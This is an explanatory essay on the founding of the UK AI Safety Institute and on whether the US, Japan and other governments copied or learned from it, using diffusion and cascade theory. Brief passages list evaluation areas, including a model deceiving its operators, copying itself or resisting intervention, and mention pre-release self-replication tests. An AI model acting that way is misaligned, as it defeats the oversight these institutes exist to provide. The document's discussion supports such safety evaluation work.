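# How the UK AI Safety Institute was copied by other governments

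## What did the UK build that others could copy?

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that evaluates advanced AI models, especially for dangerous capabilities such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The UK launched the first one on 2 November 2023, at an international summit at Bletchley Park. Within a year, six other jurisdictions had bodies with the same name or a similar purpose. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes these institutes as perhaps the first institutional model in AI governance that different governments adopted in a similar form, and notes that the UK usually gets the credit. The UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and it is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

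The institutes focus mainly on frontier models. In October 2023, GO-Science, the British government's science office, used the term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or surpass the most advanced ones of the day. At the time, these were mainly foundation models, which are very large neural networks that a company trains on huge amounts of text, images or other data and then puts to many uses. ChatGPT runs on one. Which models count as frontier changes as the field advances, so the institutes have to keep testing new ones.

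### Why governments wanted tests of their own

During the 2010s many researchers at the frontier of AI left universities for private companies and took their knowledge with them. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it also published a "system card", a document that summarised its own safety tests and its reasons for thinking the release appropriate. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who chaired the British effort from June 2023, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that September that such efforts were earnest, but that, with so much of the expertise now in companies, a state could not go on relying on them "marking their own homework" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

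The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding document, says that only a handful of private organisations were evaluating the most advanced models. Most of that work took place inside the companies, and neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. The document adds that some tests need governments, because judging whether a model would help someone attack a country requires very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

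The British government was poorly placed to use that advantage. In June, the science department employed about 1,500 civil servants but only one researcher with frontier AI experience, according to the first progress report of the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). Time also seemed short, as Hogarth told the Lords committee that the computing power used for a given model had grown by a factor of 100 million in a decade, and the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) expected a few companies to finish training markedly stronger models in the first half of 2024.

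An evaluation, in the founding document's definition, is a systematic assessment of those properties of an AI system that bear on safety. The department named four areas for the first ones:

- dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime, chemistry or biology that an attacker could turn into a weapon;
- societal impacts, among them bias, manipulation and effects on democracy;
- the strength of a system's safeguards, which testers probe by attacking them;
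- loss of control, meaning a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

Testing a model takes more than asking it questions. Hogarth told the peers that to find out how far a model could help a hacker, testers must know how to fine-tune it (train it further) and how to extend its abilities in that field. A model may be able to do more than an unskilled tester discovers, a shortfall the department called the "evaluation-capability gap". A test that turns up nothing alarming is therefore weaker evidence than one that turns up a problem, and the department did not intend its evaluations to certify any system as safe.

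In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates a model before the developer releases it. If the tests find a problem, the company can still strengthen the safeguards or delay the release. The timing matters most for models that anyone can download and run. Hogarth spoke of "irreversible proliferation" in such cases, because no one can recall the copies once they are in circulation.

### From taskforce to institute

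The UK institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and his technology secretary announced on 24 April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* gives the original aims as "sovereign" capabilities, meaning AI that the British state could rely on as its own, and broad adoption of AI across the economy. The money was for infrastructure and public-service procurement, and the first pilots were due within six months. The plan included safety largely because public trust, and therefore adoption, depended on it.

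By June the same £100 million had become funding for AI safety. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) told an industry audience on 12 June that the UK was dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government. He added that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes, and that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety. Six days later the government appointed Hogarth as chair, with safety research ahead of the summit as a key focus for the coming months. The post was unpaid, and its terms, set out in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, required him to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models.

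On 7 September the group became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI; and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. When the Lords committee asked Hogarth whether he had given up on the opportunities of AI, he replied that it was a "sequencing challenge" and that the national security risks came first.

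The UK soon divided the Taskforce's work between a new institute and the science department. On 26 October Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, announced that the UK would establish "the world's first AI Safety Institute". A week later the institute took over the Taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while the science department remained responsible for finding public-sector uses of AI and strengthening British capabilities. The government promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding as an annual amount until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money.

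The summit on 1 and 2 November gave the launch an international audience. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Their shared agenda included tools for safety testing and "relevant public sector capability", but the declaration did not commit any country to founding an institute.

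On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, this time without China, met the leading AI companies and went further, agreeing that testing should take place both before and after release. The governments planned, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in testing capacity of their own. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that Britain offered to help other countries develop that capacity through its new institute, which therefore had this task from its first day.

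### The three parts of the design

What another government could take over falls into three parts: a limited mandate, access to models by agreement, and a specialist team.

The institute's mandate covers advanced AI but gives it no regulatory power. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set it the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI and gave it three functions: evaluating systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. It also covers narrow systems, built for a single task, if their potential for harm is high. The institute does not determine government regulation and is not responsible for decisions to release models. The mandate is the easiest part to copy. The government turned an existing team into the institute within a week of announcing it, whereas a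 new regulator would normally have needed an act of Parliament.

Access to models depends on the companies' consent. Their June 2023 promise of early access was vague, and The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out at the time that nobody knew what they had pledged to share. The promise did not automatically extend to the institute, whose founding document expressed only an intention to seek the same access. At Bletchley, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, the companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. Neither the statement nor the summit text specified how early a tester would see a model, how much of it they would see, or what would happen after a bad result.

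The summit text also tasked each government with ensuring that models "developed within their countries" were tested externally. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so much of what the UK institute hoped to test fell outside that task and depended on foreign companies' goodwill. Another government could copy the wording into its own founding document and still have no model to test. The UK itself had little more than a promise at launch, since the institute's first milestone was to build its evaluation process in time for the models of 2024. The institute reported in February 2024 that pre-deployment testing had begun.

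Hogarth liked to call the team "a start-up inside government". He could not match the AI companies' salaries, so he appealed to the mission instead, recruiting from Oxford and Cambridge, from OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft, and from small AI safety non-profits. He measured the team by its researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI. The total was three when he arrived and 50 by September, and Hogarth (2023) announced at the end of October that it had reached 150. These totals show how fast he hired, but they don't measure what the team could find out about a model, and no comparable figure for results existed yet.

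By the end of October the Taskforce had 11 partners to fill gaps in its expertise, including specialists in biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by models. It also had the prospect of using Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer under construction in Bristol, for experiments too large for ordinary government machines. Hogarth had an unusually direct reporting line, to the prime minister as well as the technology secretary.

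Legally, the Taskforce was an ordinary part of the science department, not a start-up. The department's senior official was answerable for its spending, and the usual Treasury controls and conflict-of-interest rules applied. Another government could easily copy that legal form, but would find it harder to get its leader's attention and to recruit researchers willing to take a large pay cut.

### Why a research body and not a regulator

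Sunak gave his reasons in the October speech. He said his presumption was to encourage innovation, and he asked how anyone could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". A government white paper in March 2023 had already left AI to the existing regulators, each in its own sector. The institute was meant to supply facts for those regulators and for any later legislation. Sunak also argued that leadership in safe AI would bring jobs and investment to Britain.

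The UK institute could see unreleased models only with the developers' consent, and its lack of power to forbid a release probably made that consent easier to get. A company takes a larger risk when it gives a model to a body that can forbid the release than when it gives one to a research group. The founders did not spell out this further advantage of the design.

Critics saw the same feature as the main defect. In a reaction published by the Science Media Centre after the speech, one expert complained that the plan would identify problems "without any actual mechanism to limit their potential harm", so that companies would in practice still be judging their own safety. The objection is sound as far as it goes, because the institute can tell a company and a minister that a model is dangerous, but neither has to act. Ministers could answer that they would not otherwise have known of the danger,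 and that a law to deal with it could come later, though the strength of that answer depends on whether such a law is passed.

Others doubted the focus. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reports that civil society groups at the summit asked governments to regulate well-established harms first. In the Lords, Baroness Harding noted that the advisory board had no ethicist and worried that the team would come from a single discipline. Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge, told the same hearing that £100 million was small compared with a public research budget of roughly £7 billion a year, and that ministers had paid little attention to the AI programmes they already funded. He added that a central expert group absorbs new technical knowledge quickly but struggles to spread it through the rest of an organisation.

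The founders acknowledged some of the precedents they drew on. Both press releases on the Taskforce cited the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, as a model for working quickly and delegating authority to the chair. Hogarth also adopted a comparison with the Warnock report, which had laid the groundwork for British law on fertility treatment and embryo research. He thought the state had managed that technology well because the public sector had real expertise in it, and that the public sector lacked such expertise in AI.

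Neither precedent involved testing models, a practice that came from outside government. ARC Evals, a non-profit and one of the Taskforce's first partners, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test, before release, whether their systems could copy themselves and adapt without human help. The UK added a publicly funded state body to do such work, with access to secret knowledge. The founders named no foreign institute as a template and called theirs the first of its kind.

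### The governments that followed

When the institute opened, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced partnerships with an American institute of the same name and with the government of Singapore. Araujo and colleagues counted six jurisdictions besides the UK with such institutes by October 2024, and South Korea followed later.

- United States: November 2023
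- European Union: early 2024
- Japan: February 2024
- Canada: April 2024 (funding announced)
- Singapore: May 2024
- France: by October 2024
- South Korea: after October 2024

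## How can imitation be told apart from learning?

A government imitates when it adopts a design because respected peers have it, without evidence that the design works. It learns when it observes a design's results, revises its estimate of how well the design works, and acts on the new estimate. Both processes can produce similar institutes, so similarity alone does not show why governments founded them. Each later institute is some evidence that the British design is good if the government that founded it learned, but not if it only imitated.

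Sociologists have studied the difference between imitation and learning to explain why organisations of the same kind come to resemble one another, and political scientists have studied it to explain why laws and programmes spread from one government to another.

### Why organisations come to resemble one another

An organisation can adopt a structure because it helps with the work or, as Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations*, because society expects modern organisations to have certain departments and procedures. Meeting these shared expectations, which Meyer and Rowan called myths, gives an organisation legitimacy, which helps it obtain resources and survive. When such a structure does not suit the daily work, staff keep the two apart, which is called decoupling. For example, a company might set up an ethics committee but go on making its decisions in other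 meetings. Inspection would expose the gap, so people inside and outside the organisation rely on confidence and good faith instead.

DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, argued that once a group of organisations becomes a recognisable field, leaders who try to change their organisations make them more alike. They called this isomorphism, or sameness of form, and traced it to three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on, such as a state that funds it. Normative pressure comes from the professions, since people with the same training bring the same ideas of good practice to every employer. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. Managers who do not understand the technology they work with, or cannot say exactly what their organisation should achieve, can find an answer with little effort by copying an organisation that looks successful.

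In this theory, copying is a reasonable response to uncertainty, and managers copy more when they are more uncertain. The British science department was clearly uncertain about frontier AI in June 2023, when it had only one researcher with experience in the field. Governments with smaller AI industries than Britain's probably were too.

Several pressures can act on one organisation at once. *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) retells a case that DiMaggio and Powell observed at WNET, a public television station in New York. The federal government had cut the station's funding, and it had to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. Consultants then advised it to reorganise its many small, autonomous departments from the top down, which would make it seem modern. The station came to look like any other broadcaster, and someone who saw only the new structure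 could not have told which pressure had produced it.

The theory explains similarity almost too easily, because nearly any likeness between two organisations fits one of its three pressures. Beckert (2010) argues that the same mechanisms can also make organisations less alike. Identifying the cause therefore requires evidence of how the decision came about, as well as a comparison of the finished organisations.

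Scholars of development have applied the idea to whole states. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) asked how countries could take part in development programmes for so long and gain so little administrative capability. Part of their answer is "isomorphic mimicry", in which governments adopt the outward forms of institutions that work elsewhere and so hide a persistent lack of function. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, in *Looking like a state*, say that "looks like" then takes the place of "does". Devpolicy's *Isomorphic mimicry*, a commentary on the argument, gives the example that a government can create a health ministry easily enough, but making hospitals and clinics run well is much harder.

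A government may copy a peer blindly and still end up with a working institute, because mimetic pressure concerns the motive for adopting a structure. Whether the result is form without function depends on what the government builds afterwards.

### How policies spread from one government to another

Political scientists call it diffusion when one government's policy influences another's. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2011) distinguishes four possible explanations: expert communities and international organisations define what a good policy is, powerful states and lenders threaten sanctions or promise aid, governments compete for investment and exports, or governments learn from one another. Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017), in *Policy Diffusion*, describe policymakers as learning when they respond to a policy's success or failure elsewhere, and as emulating, a common term for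 imitating, when they respond to how appropriate the policy seems.

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, say that a learner focuses on the action, while an imitator focuses on the actor. For example, a child who avoids a hot burner after watching someone touch it has learned, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did, without considering the consequences, has imitated.

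Shipan and Volden looked for the difference in data on the 675 largest cities in the United States from 1975 to 2000. They recorded when each city first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, or young people's access to tobacco. For each year a city still lacked such a law, they estimated the odds that it would adopt one, using a separate measure for each mechanism. The table shows the effects they found when they examined one mechanism at a time.

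| Mechanism | Measure | Effect on the odds of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population living in cities with the law | 49% higher for a rise of 10 percentage points |
| Competition | Population of nearby cities without the law, relative to the city's own | 33% lower for a rise of one standard deviation |
| Imitation | Whether the nearest bigger city has the law | About three times as high if it does |
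| Coercion | Whether the state has a similar law, or forbids local ones | 26% lower with a state law, 94% lower with a ban on local laws |

Imitation looks very strong in these figures, but a city can also learn from a bigger neighbour. When Shipan and Volden put all the mechanisms into one model, the estimate for imitation fell to less than half its earlier size, mostly because the model included the measure of learning. A bigger neighbour's law now raised the odds of adoption by a little under 60 percent. The estimate for learning fell by only about a fifth. A researcher who tested for imitation alone would have greatly overstated its effect.

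Shipan and Volden also used timing to tell the mechanisms apart. They expected an imitator to copy quickly or not at all, whereas evidence about a policy's effects stays useful for years. When they repeated the analysis using conditions from two years earlier, the estimate for imitation again fell by nearly half, while those for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. Imitation was also weaker in larger cities. A bigger neighbour's law raised the odds of adoption by 59 percent in a city of 50,000 people, by 34 percent in a city of 500,000, and not at all at about 1.2 million. Larger cities learned more from others, which Shipan and Volden attribute to their larger and more professional governments.

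Shipan and Volden measured only the opportunity to learn, meaning how many people already lived under a law that officials could have studied. They did not observe whether officials had studied any results. They defend this measure by arguing that the smoking laws were clear successes, since cities rarely repealed them and health researchers found that such laws could reduce smoking without hurting restaurants. If evidence of success had been limited, they add, it would have been harder to say what cities learned from one another. AI safety institutes have no such record of success, so the number of existing institutes is a poor measure of how much a new founder could have learned from them.

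### When following others is rational

A government that has no results to look at may treat other governments' choices as evidence instead. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) explain this kind of behaviour in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. They define an informational cascade as a situation in which someone who has watched others choose does best to follow them, whatever his own information suggests.

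Suppose governments decide one after another whether to found an institute on the British model. At the start, the design is equally likely to be good or bad. Each government receives a private signal, such as advice from its own experts, which is right with probability 2/3. It also sees the earlier governments' choices, but not their signals. It adopts the design if it thinks the design is more likely good than bad, and follows its own signal if it is undecided.

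A positive signal is twice as likely if the design is good than if it is bad (2/3 against 1/3), so it doubles the odds that the design is good, and a negative signal halves them. The first government follows its signal. If it adopts, the others can infer that its signal was positive, and the odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1. The second government then adopts if its own signal is positive. If its signal is negative, the odds return to 1:1, which leaves it undecided, and it declines. If it adopts, the others can therefore infer a second positive signal, and the odds rise to 4:1.

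The third government starts from those odds. A negative signal lowers them to 2:1, so the government still sees a 2/3 chance that the design is good, and it adopts. It would also have adopted after a positive signal, so other governments can't learn from its choice which signal it received. The fourth government and every later one therefore start from the same odds as the third.

A hundred adoptions then contain no more evidence than the first two. Even a bad design has a one in nine chance of getting two positive signals at the start, which sets off a cascade of adoptions. If the next eight governments all receive negative signals, they still adopt it, although the ten signals together would put the odds at 64 to 1 against the design.

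Now suppose that an auditor publishes a critical report on the British institute, and that such a report is four times as likely to appear if the design is bad. The report cuts the odds that the design is good from 4:1 to 1:1. A third government's decision then depends on its own private signal again. With a negative signal, it sees a 1/3 chance that the design is good and declines, while with a positive one it sees a 2/3 chance and adopts.

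| What everyone can see | Probability that the design is good, after a negative signal | Probability that the design is good, after a positive signal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3, declines | 2/3, adopts |
| One adoption | 1/2, undecided and declines | 4/5, adopts |
| Two or more adoptions | 2/3, adopts | 8/9, adopts |
| Two adoptions and the critical report | 1/3, declines | 2/3, adopts |

The report would have the same effect after a hundred adoptions in a row as after two, because the last 98 added no evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this to explain why a little new public information can overturn behaviour that a large population shares.

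The third government in the example is hard to classify. It has seen no results, sets aside its own experts' advice and does what its predecessors did, as an imitator would, but it also wants a design that works and draws the correct conclusion from the evidence it has, as a learner would. The two motives can be told apart only when something changes. After a critical report, a government that simply wants to resemble Britain will keep its institute as long as Britain keeps its own, whereas a government in a cascade will reconsider. A government in a cascade would also become less confident if it learned that the first two governments had relied on the same adviser, because their two adoptions would then count as only one piece of evidence.

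Real governments can escape a cascade in ways the example omits. Officials can ask their counterparts why they adopted the design, which reveals the private signals. A government can also start with a small office and enlarge it later, and the size of its commitment shows others how confident it is. A pure cascade is therefore less likely among allies who talk to each other regularly.

### Five tests

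Shipan and Volden had more than 30,000 observations, one for each city, year and type of law. The handful of AI safety institutes is too few for the same analysis, so researchers have to examine each government's decision separately. The theories suggest five questions to ask about each decision.

| Test | What to expect of an imitator | What to expect of a learner |
|---|---|---|
| Did the decision come before or after results existed? | It decides soon after a respected peer, without waiting for results | It decides once there are results to study |
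| Do the stated reasons cite results or peers? | It names the governments it wants to join | It names what an existing institute found or achieved |
| Did it select parts to fit local needs? | It takes the design whole, including parts it cannot use | It keeps what worked and suits its situation |
| Did capacity follow the name? | It may stop at the name and the launch | It pays for the parts that make the design work |
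| How did it react when the original changed? | It changes along with the original | It changes if the evidence behind the change applies to it too |

A government in a cascade will tend to look like an imitator in the first two tests and like a learner in the last.

Timing is the easiest of these to check. A government that acted before the UK institute had results cannot have learned from them, but every other explanation remains open. Acting later makes learning possible without showing that it happened. The test also depends heavily on what counts as a result. Shipan and Volden note that policymakers can see at once how another government got a policy adopted, but may need months or years to judge its effects. A month after Bletchley, a foreign official could already have learned how quickly a government can found such an institute, but not whether its tests make anyone safer. Official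 dates can also mislead, because some governments decide long before they announce anything and others announce a plan before settling it.

A government's stated reasons are the most direct evidence of its motive, but it writes them for an audience. If Meyer and Rowan are right that organisations seek legitimacy, a government that imitated has good reason to cite evidence afterwards. Conversely, a government that studied the British results closely may thank its ally in the press release and leave the results out. A reference to peers can also reflect a judgement about quality. Shipan and Volden observe that policymakers may see a policy as successful when many others have adopted it and nobody has dropped it. Internal drafts and testimony to parliament are better evidence than launch announcements, especially if they record which alternatives officials considered and why they rejected them.

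A government that copies only some parts of a design has at least thought about them separately. The opposite would be a country with no frontier developer copying the clause about testing models developed at home. But a government may also drop a part because it has no money for it, or because its constitution gives the task to someone else, and an observer could mistake this for a considered choice. Beckert argues that imitation and pressure can themselves lead to different designs, so a difference alone doesn't show that a government has learned. Copying a whole design can also be sensible when nobody knows which part makes it successful, since parts can be removed later.

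Staff, budgets, access to models and completed evaluations show whether an institute has capacity as well as the name. If it has none of these some years after its launch, it exists in name only, and its founders were probably after the appearance of capacity. Early on, the same gap means much less, because hiring takes time. Pritchett and colleagues warn against "premature load bearing", or placing unrealistic expectations on young systems, which undercuts the learning that would have made them stronger. A government may also have learned the right lesson but lack the money to apply it, while a rich imitator can copy the staff and budget along with the name. Devpolicy criticises Pritchett and colleagues for judging success by general governance indicators, which arguably makes the record look worse than it is. The risk of underestimating success is greater still with AI safety institutes,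 because some of their results are too sensitive to publish.

The last test uses a second decision by the same government. Researchers can study how governments abandon policies in the same way they study how governments adopt them (Gilardi, 2016). When the UK renamed its institute in February 2025, every government with a similar body had to decide whether to do the same. A government looks like an imitator if it follows such a change without any new evidence, and like a learner if it examines the reasons and decides not to follow.

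A government that doesn't follow a later UK change may have decided against it on the merits, or may only be avoiding the effort of amending laws, contracts and letterheads. It may also have copied the UK in 2024 and since lost interest, which would fit Shipan and Volden's finding that imitation is short-lived. Simultaneous changes are just as hard to interpret, because an election or a new generation of models can push several governments in the same direction.

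### Other reasons for similar institutes

A government that did not learn from British results may not have imitated Britain either. The simplest alternative is that several governments met the same problem separately. They all saw the same chatbots appear within months of each other, and their officials could conclude on their own that the state needed people able to test them. *Transnational diffusion* defines diffusion as a consequence of interdependence, so such similarity does not count as diffusion. If each government draws similar lessons from evidence about the problem, the process is convergent learning. Shipan and Volden included each city's income and education and the state's smoking rate in their models to avoid mistaking similar conditions for influence.

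With so few institutes, arbitrary details are a better guide to whether one government copied another. A government may have wanted to test models because it faced the same problem as Britain, but that does not explain why it chose the name "AI Safety Institute" or repeated an unusual phrase from the British founding document. Such details show that someone had read the British text, but not whether evidence or prestige persuaded them.

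The coercive explanation is that governments created institutes under pressure from allies. In the strong form of coercion, which Shipan and Volden describe for trade sanctions and international lenders, a state is penalised for refusing. No government faced that kind of pressure at Bletchley, but a milder form is plausible, in which a government wants a seat at the next summit and knows that its hosts expect it to bring an institute. In that case, announcements should cluster around summits and state visits, and the founding papers should mention commitments to particular partners. A government that merely admired Britain might also choose a summit for its announcement, so the dates alone cannot show whether it was under pressure.

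Shared experts can produce similar institutes without any government looking at another. DiMaggio and Powell call this normative pressure, and it works through people who have the same training and move between employers. Harrison reports that they gave the example of consulting firms, which spread a few organisational models across the United States. Frontier AI safety is a small field, and the same researchers could easily have advised several governments. Evidence of this would be the same names in the acknowledgements and on the advisory boards of more than one institute. Governments learn through these advisers if the advisers bring good evidence from other countries, but the advisers may bring only the habits of their profession.

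Finally, AI companies may prefer to deal with a familiar kind of institute. A company that has worked out security rules and a contract with one institute can reuse them with a second of the same form, but would have to negotiate new ones with a different kind of body. A government that wants access to unreleased models therefore has a practical reason to copy the British form, even if it doubts that form is the best. Shipan and Volden allow for a similar effect under competition, where adoption is more likely because uniform infrastructure benefits everyone who joins. If this explanation is correct, the institutes should be most alike in the things companies deal with, such as confidentiality terms and the lack of a veto over releases, and much less alike in things companies never see, such as pay scales.

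## When did each government decide, and what could it have known?

The United States, Japan and Canada announced their institutes before the UK institute had published any evaluation results. Singapore and South Korea announced theirs the same week the first results came out, which left no time to study them. So none of the five can have decided to create an institute because the UK's published evaluations had proved useful. Each could still have known other things about the UK institute, and their stated reasons differ a good deal.

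### What Britain had published

From November 2023 to the following May, the UK institute (UK AISI) published plans, methods and figures about its team. In early February 2024 it reported that pre-deployment testing had begun, but gave no results. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), which described the institute's methods, followed on 9 February. By then the institute had two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations. The researchers had just over 165 years of combined experience, slightly more than the 150 that Hogarth had announced the previous October. A foreign official could learn from these publications how Britain was hiring and what it planned to test, but not whether the tests had found anything.

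The UK institute published its first results on 20 May 2024, six and a half months after its launch. According to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024), it had screened five leading models and released only part of what it found. It called the models red, purple, green, blue and yellow, and outsiders could not tell whether it had tested the companies' latest versions. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* adds that the institute declined to say whose models they were and presented the results only as a snapshot of what the models could do.

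These results showed that a state body could obtain leading models and test them within a few months of its launch, but not whether any company had changed a model because of a test, since nobody outside could match a result to a product. On the same day, UK AISI listed its other achievements since February. It had released Inspect, a free software platform for running evaluations, published an international scientific report on AI safety, agreed a partnership with Canada and expanded its technical team to more than 30 researchers. It also announced an office in San Francisco. The list was respectable for three months' work, but it covered only what the institute had made and arranged, so a government could not have learned from it whether such an institute makes AI safer.

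The first full report on a pre-deployment test, written jointly by the UK and US institutes, appeared on 19 November 2024. It covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All five governments had made their announcements by late May, about six months earlier.

| Government | Announced | British evidence public by then | Opened | British evidence public by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
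| United States | 1 November 2023 | Progress reports of the Taskforce; the institute itself had not yet launched | First director appointed in February 2024 | Methods, and a statement that testing had begun |
| Japan | 21 December 2023 | Founding document and plans | 14 February 2024 | Methods, and a statement that testing had begun |
| Canada | 7 April 2024 | Methods, and a statement that testing had begun | November 2024 | Partial results on five unnamed models |
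| Singapore | May 2024 | Partial results, only days old | No new body: a centre founded in June 2022 took the title | The same |
| South Korea | May 2024 | Partial results, only days old | November 2024 | Partial results; the first full report appeared the same month |

The announcement date is better for the timing test, because after it a government would have had to back out publicly. The opening date helps show whether a government used British experience to shape an institute it had already promised. Canada and South Korea had about half a year between announcement and opening in which to do so.

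Some of the public evidence was unfavourable. In late April 2024 the press reported that many companies had not yet let governments test their unreleased models. On 17 May, according to Computer Weekly, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, questioned how effective the UK institute was and whether testing models was the right approach to safety. This was the closest equivalent to the critical report that stops a cascade in the previous section's example. Singapore and South Korea went ahead a few days later, but no government would have cancelled a summit announcement at such short notice. Canada and South Korea still opened their institutes in November, which is better evidence that the criticism had not deterred them, because by then both had had time to reconsider. They may have thought the criticism was wrong, thought their own institutes could do better, or paid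 no attention to it.

### Washington made its plans alongside London

Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, told the Bletchley summit on 1 November 2023 that the United States would create its own AI Safety Institute. Sunak had announced the British one six days before, and he launched it the day after her speech. We can't tell from these dates alone whether the American institute was a very hasty copy or not a copy.

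Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) provides the best evidence of what Washington had planned. A British official said that the US had told Britain months earlier about its plans for an institute and had meant the announcement to coincide with the summit. An American official said that the administration had worked very closely with London on the summit and the announcements. Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, had complained that the US "cut across the summit" and had called the timing insensitive. Both officials were trying to play down a quarrel, so they had a motive to exaggerate how early and how friendly the contacts were.

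Still, the claim is plausible. The new institute was to carry out work that President Biden's long executive order on AI, signed on 30 October, gave to the Commerce Department. Officials cannot have drafted that order in the four days after Sunak's speech, so the work was already planned, though they might have decided quite late to have an institute do it.

If the British official was right, the Americans were making their plans while the UK institute was still the Frontier AI Taskforce. They could have taken the idea of a small expert team inside government from the Taskforce, or reached it themselves, since the US had most of the leading AI companies and a standards agency interested in the subject. The shared name is harder to explain as coincidence, because two governments do not usually choose "AI Safety Institute" within a week of each other without having talked. But after months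 of contact, either government could have taken the name from the other, or they could have agreed on it together.

The US government gave domestic reasons for creating its institute. Raimondo (2023), in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, said that the institute would exist "to fulfill priorities of the Executive Order". It would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) cited NIST's long history of developing standards. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the institute's first job was to put into practice NIST's existing guide, the AI Risk Management Framework.

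All three texts name Britain as a partner. Raimondo welcomed the British launch and promised a formal partnership. The White House looked forward to sharing information with peers abroad, including "the UK’s planned AI Safety Institute". Neither Raimondo nor the White House cited the British institute as a reason for having an American one.

That silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the administration had come to London to claim leadership on AI. While Raimondo was at Bletchley, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy. *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023) relays White House background notes saying that Harris would "re-assert US global leadership on AI" and present American domestic policy as a model for the world. A government with that message was unlikely to credit an ally with the idea, even if it had borrowed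 it.

Harris also wanted "safety" to have a broader meaning. In her notes, she acknowledged that many people wanted governments to concentrate on catastrophic threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, but argued that bias, discrimination and misinformation deserved action too. The White House therefore asked its institute for guidance that regulators could use on watermarking, privacy and algorithmic discrimination. The American institute had the same name as the British one from the start, but its sponsors disagreed publicly about what that name should cover.

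Araujo and colleagues, by contrast, write that the British process leading up to Bletchley "heavily influenced" the American and Japanese institutes as well as the UK's own. It clearly influenced the date of the American announcement, which Washington chose to make at the summit. Their claim is unsupported as it applies to the institute's design, because they expressly leave aside the question of why such institutes emerged. On the evidence from 2023, the American institute is better described as a parallel project, planned in contact with London, than as a copy.

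British experience may have mattered more once the American institute existed. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and Raimondo signed a memorandum on joint testing on 1 April 2024. Donelan told TIME that the agreement would let the Americans "lean on us a little bit" while they set up their institute, because the British one was "up and running and fully functioning". She was promoting her own institute, which had not yet published a result. But American officials who took up her offer could have learned a good deal about running the institute their government had decided to create five months earlier.

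### Japan decided within seven weeks

On 14 December 2023 a committee of Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party called for the urgent creation of an AI safety institute. In *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (2023), an "urgent proposal" on AI safety and use, the committee argued that the world was already looking beyond rule-making to more concrete work. It cited the British summit, the American and British institutes, guidelines for secure AI development from agencies in 18 countries, and Biden's executive order. It wanted the Japanese institute to work across ministries, bring in experts on national security and cybersecurity, and cooperate closely with the two existing institutes.

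Prime Minister Fumio Kishida agreed a week later. The Japanese Cabinet Office's minutes, *第７回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), record three reasons he gave his AI Strategy Council on 21 December: international awareness of AI safety was growing, Britain and the United States had created bodies to research it, and Japan needed a body that could work with them on evaluation methods and standards. He set January as the target, and the institute opened on 14 February.

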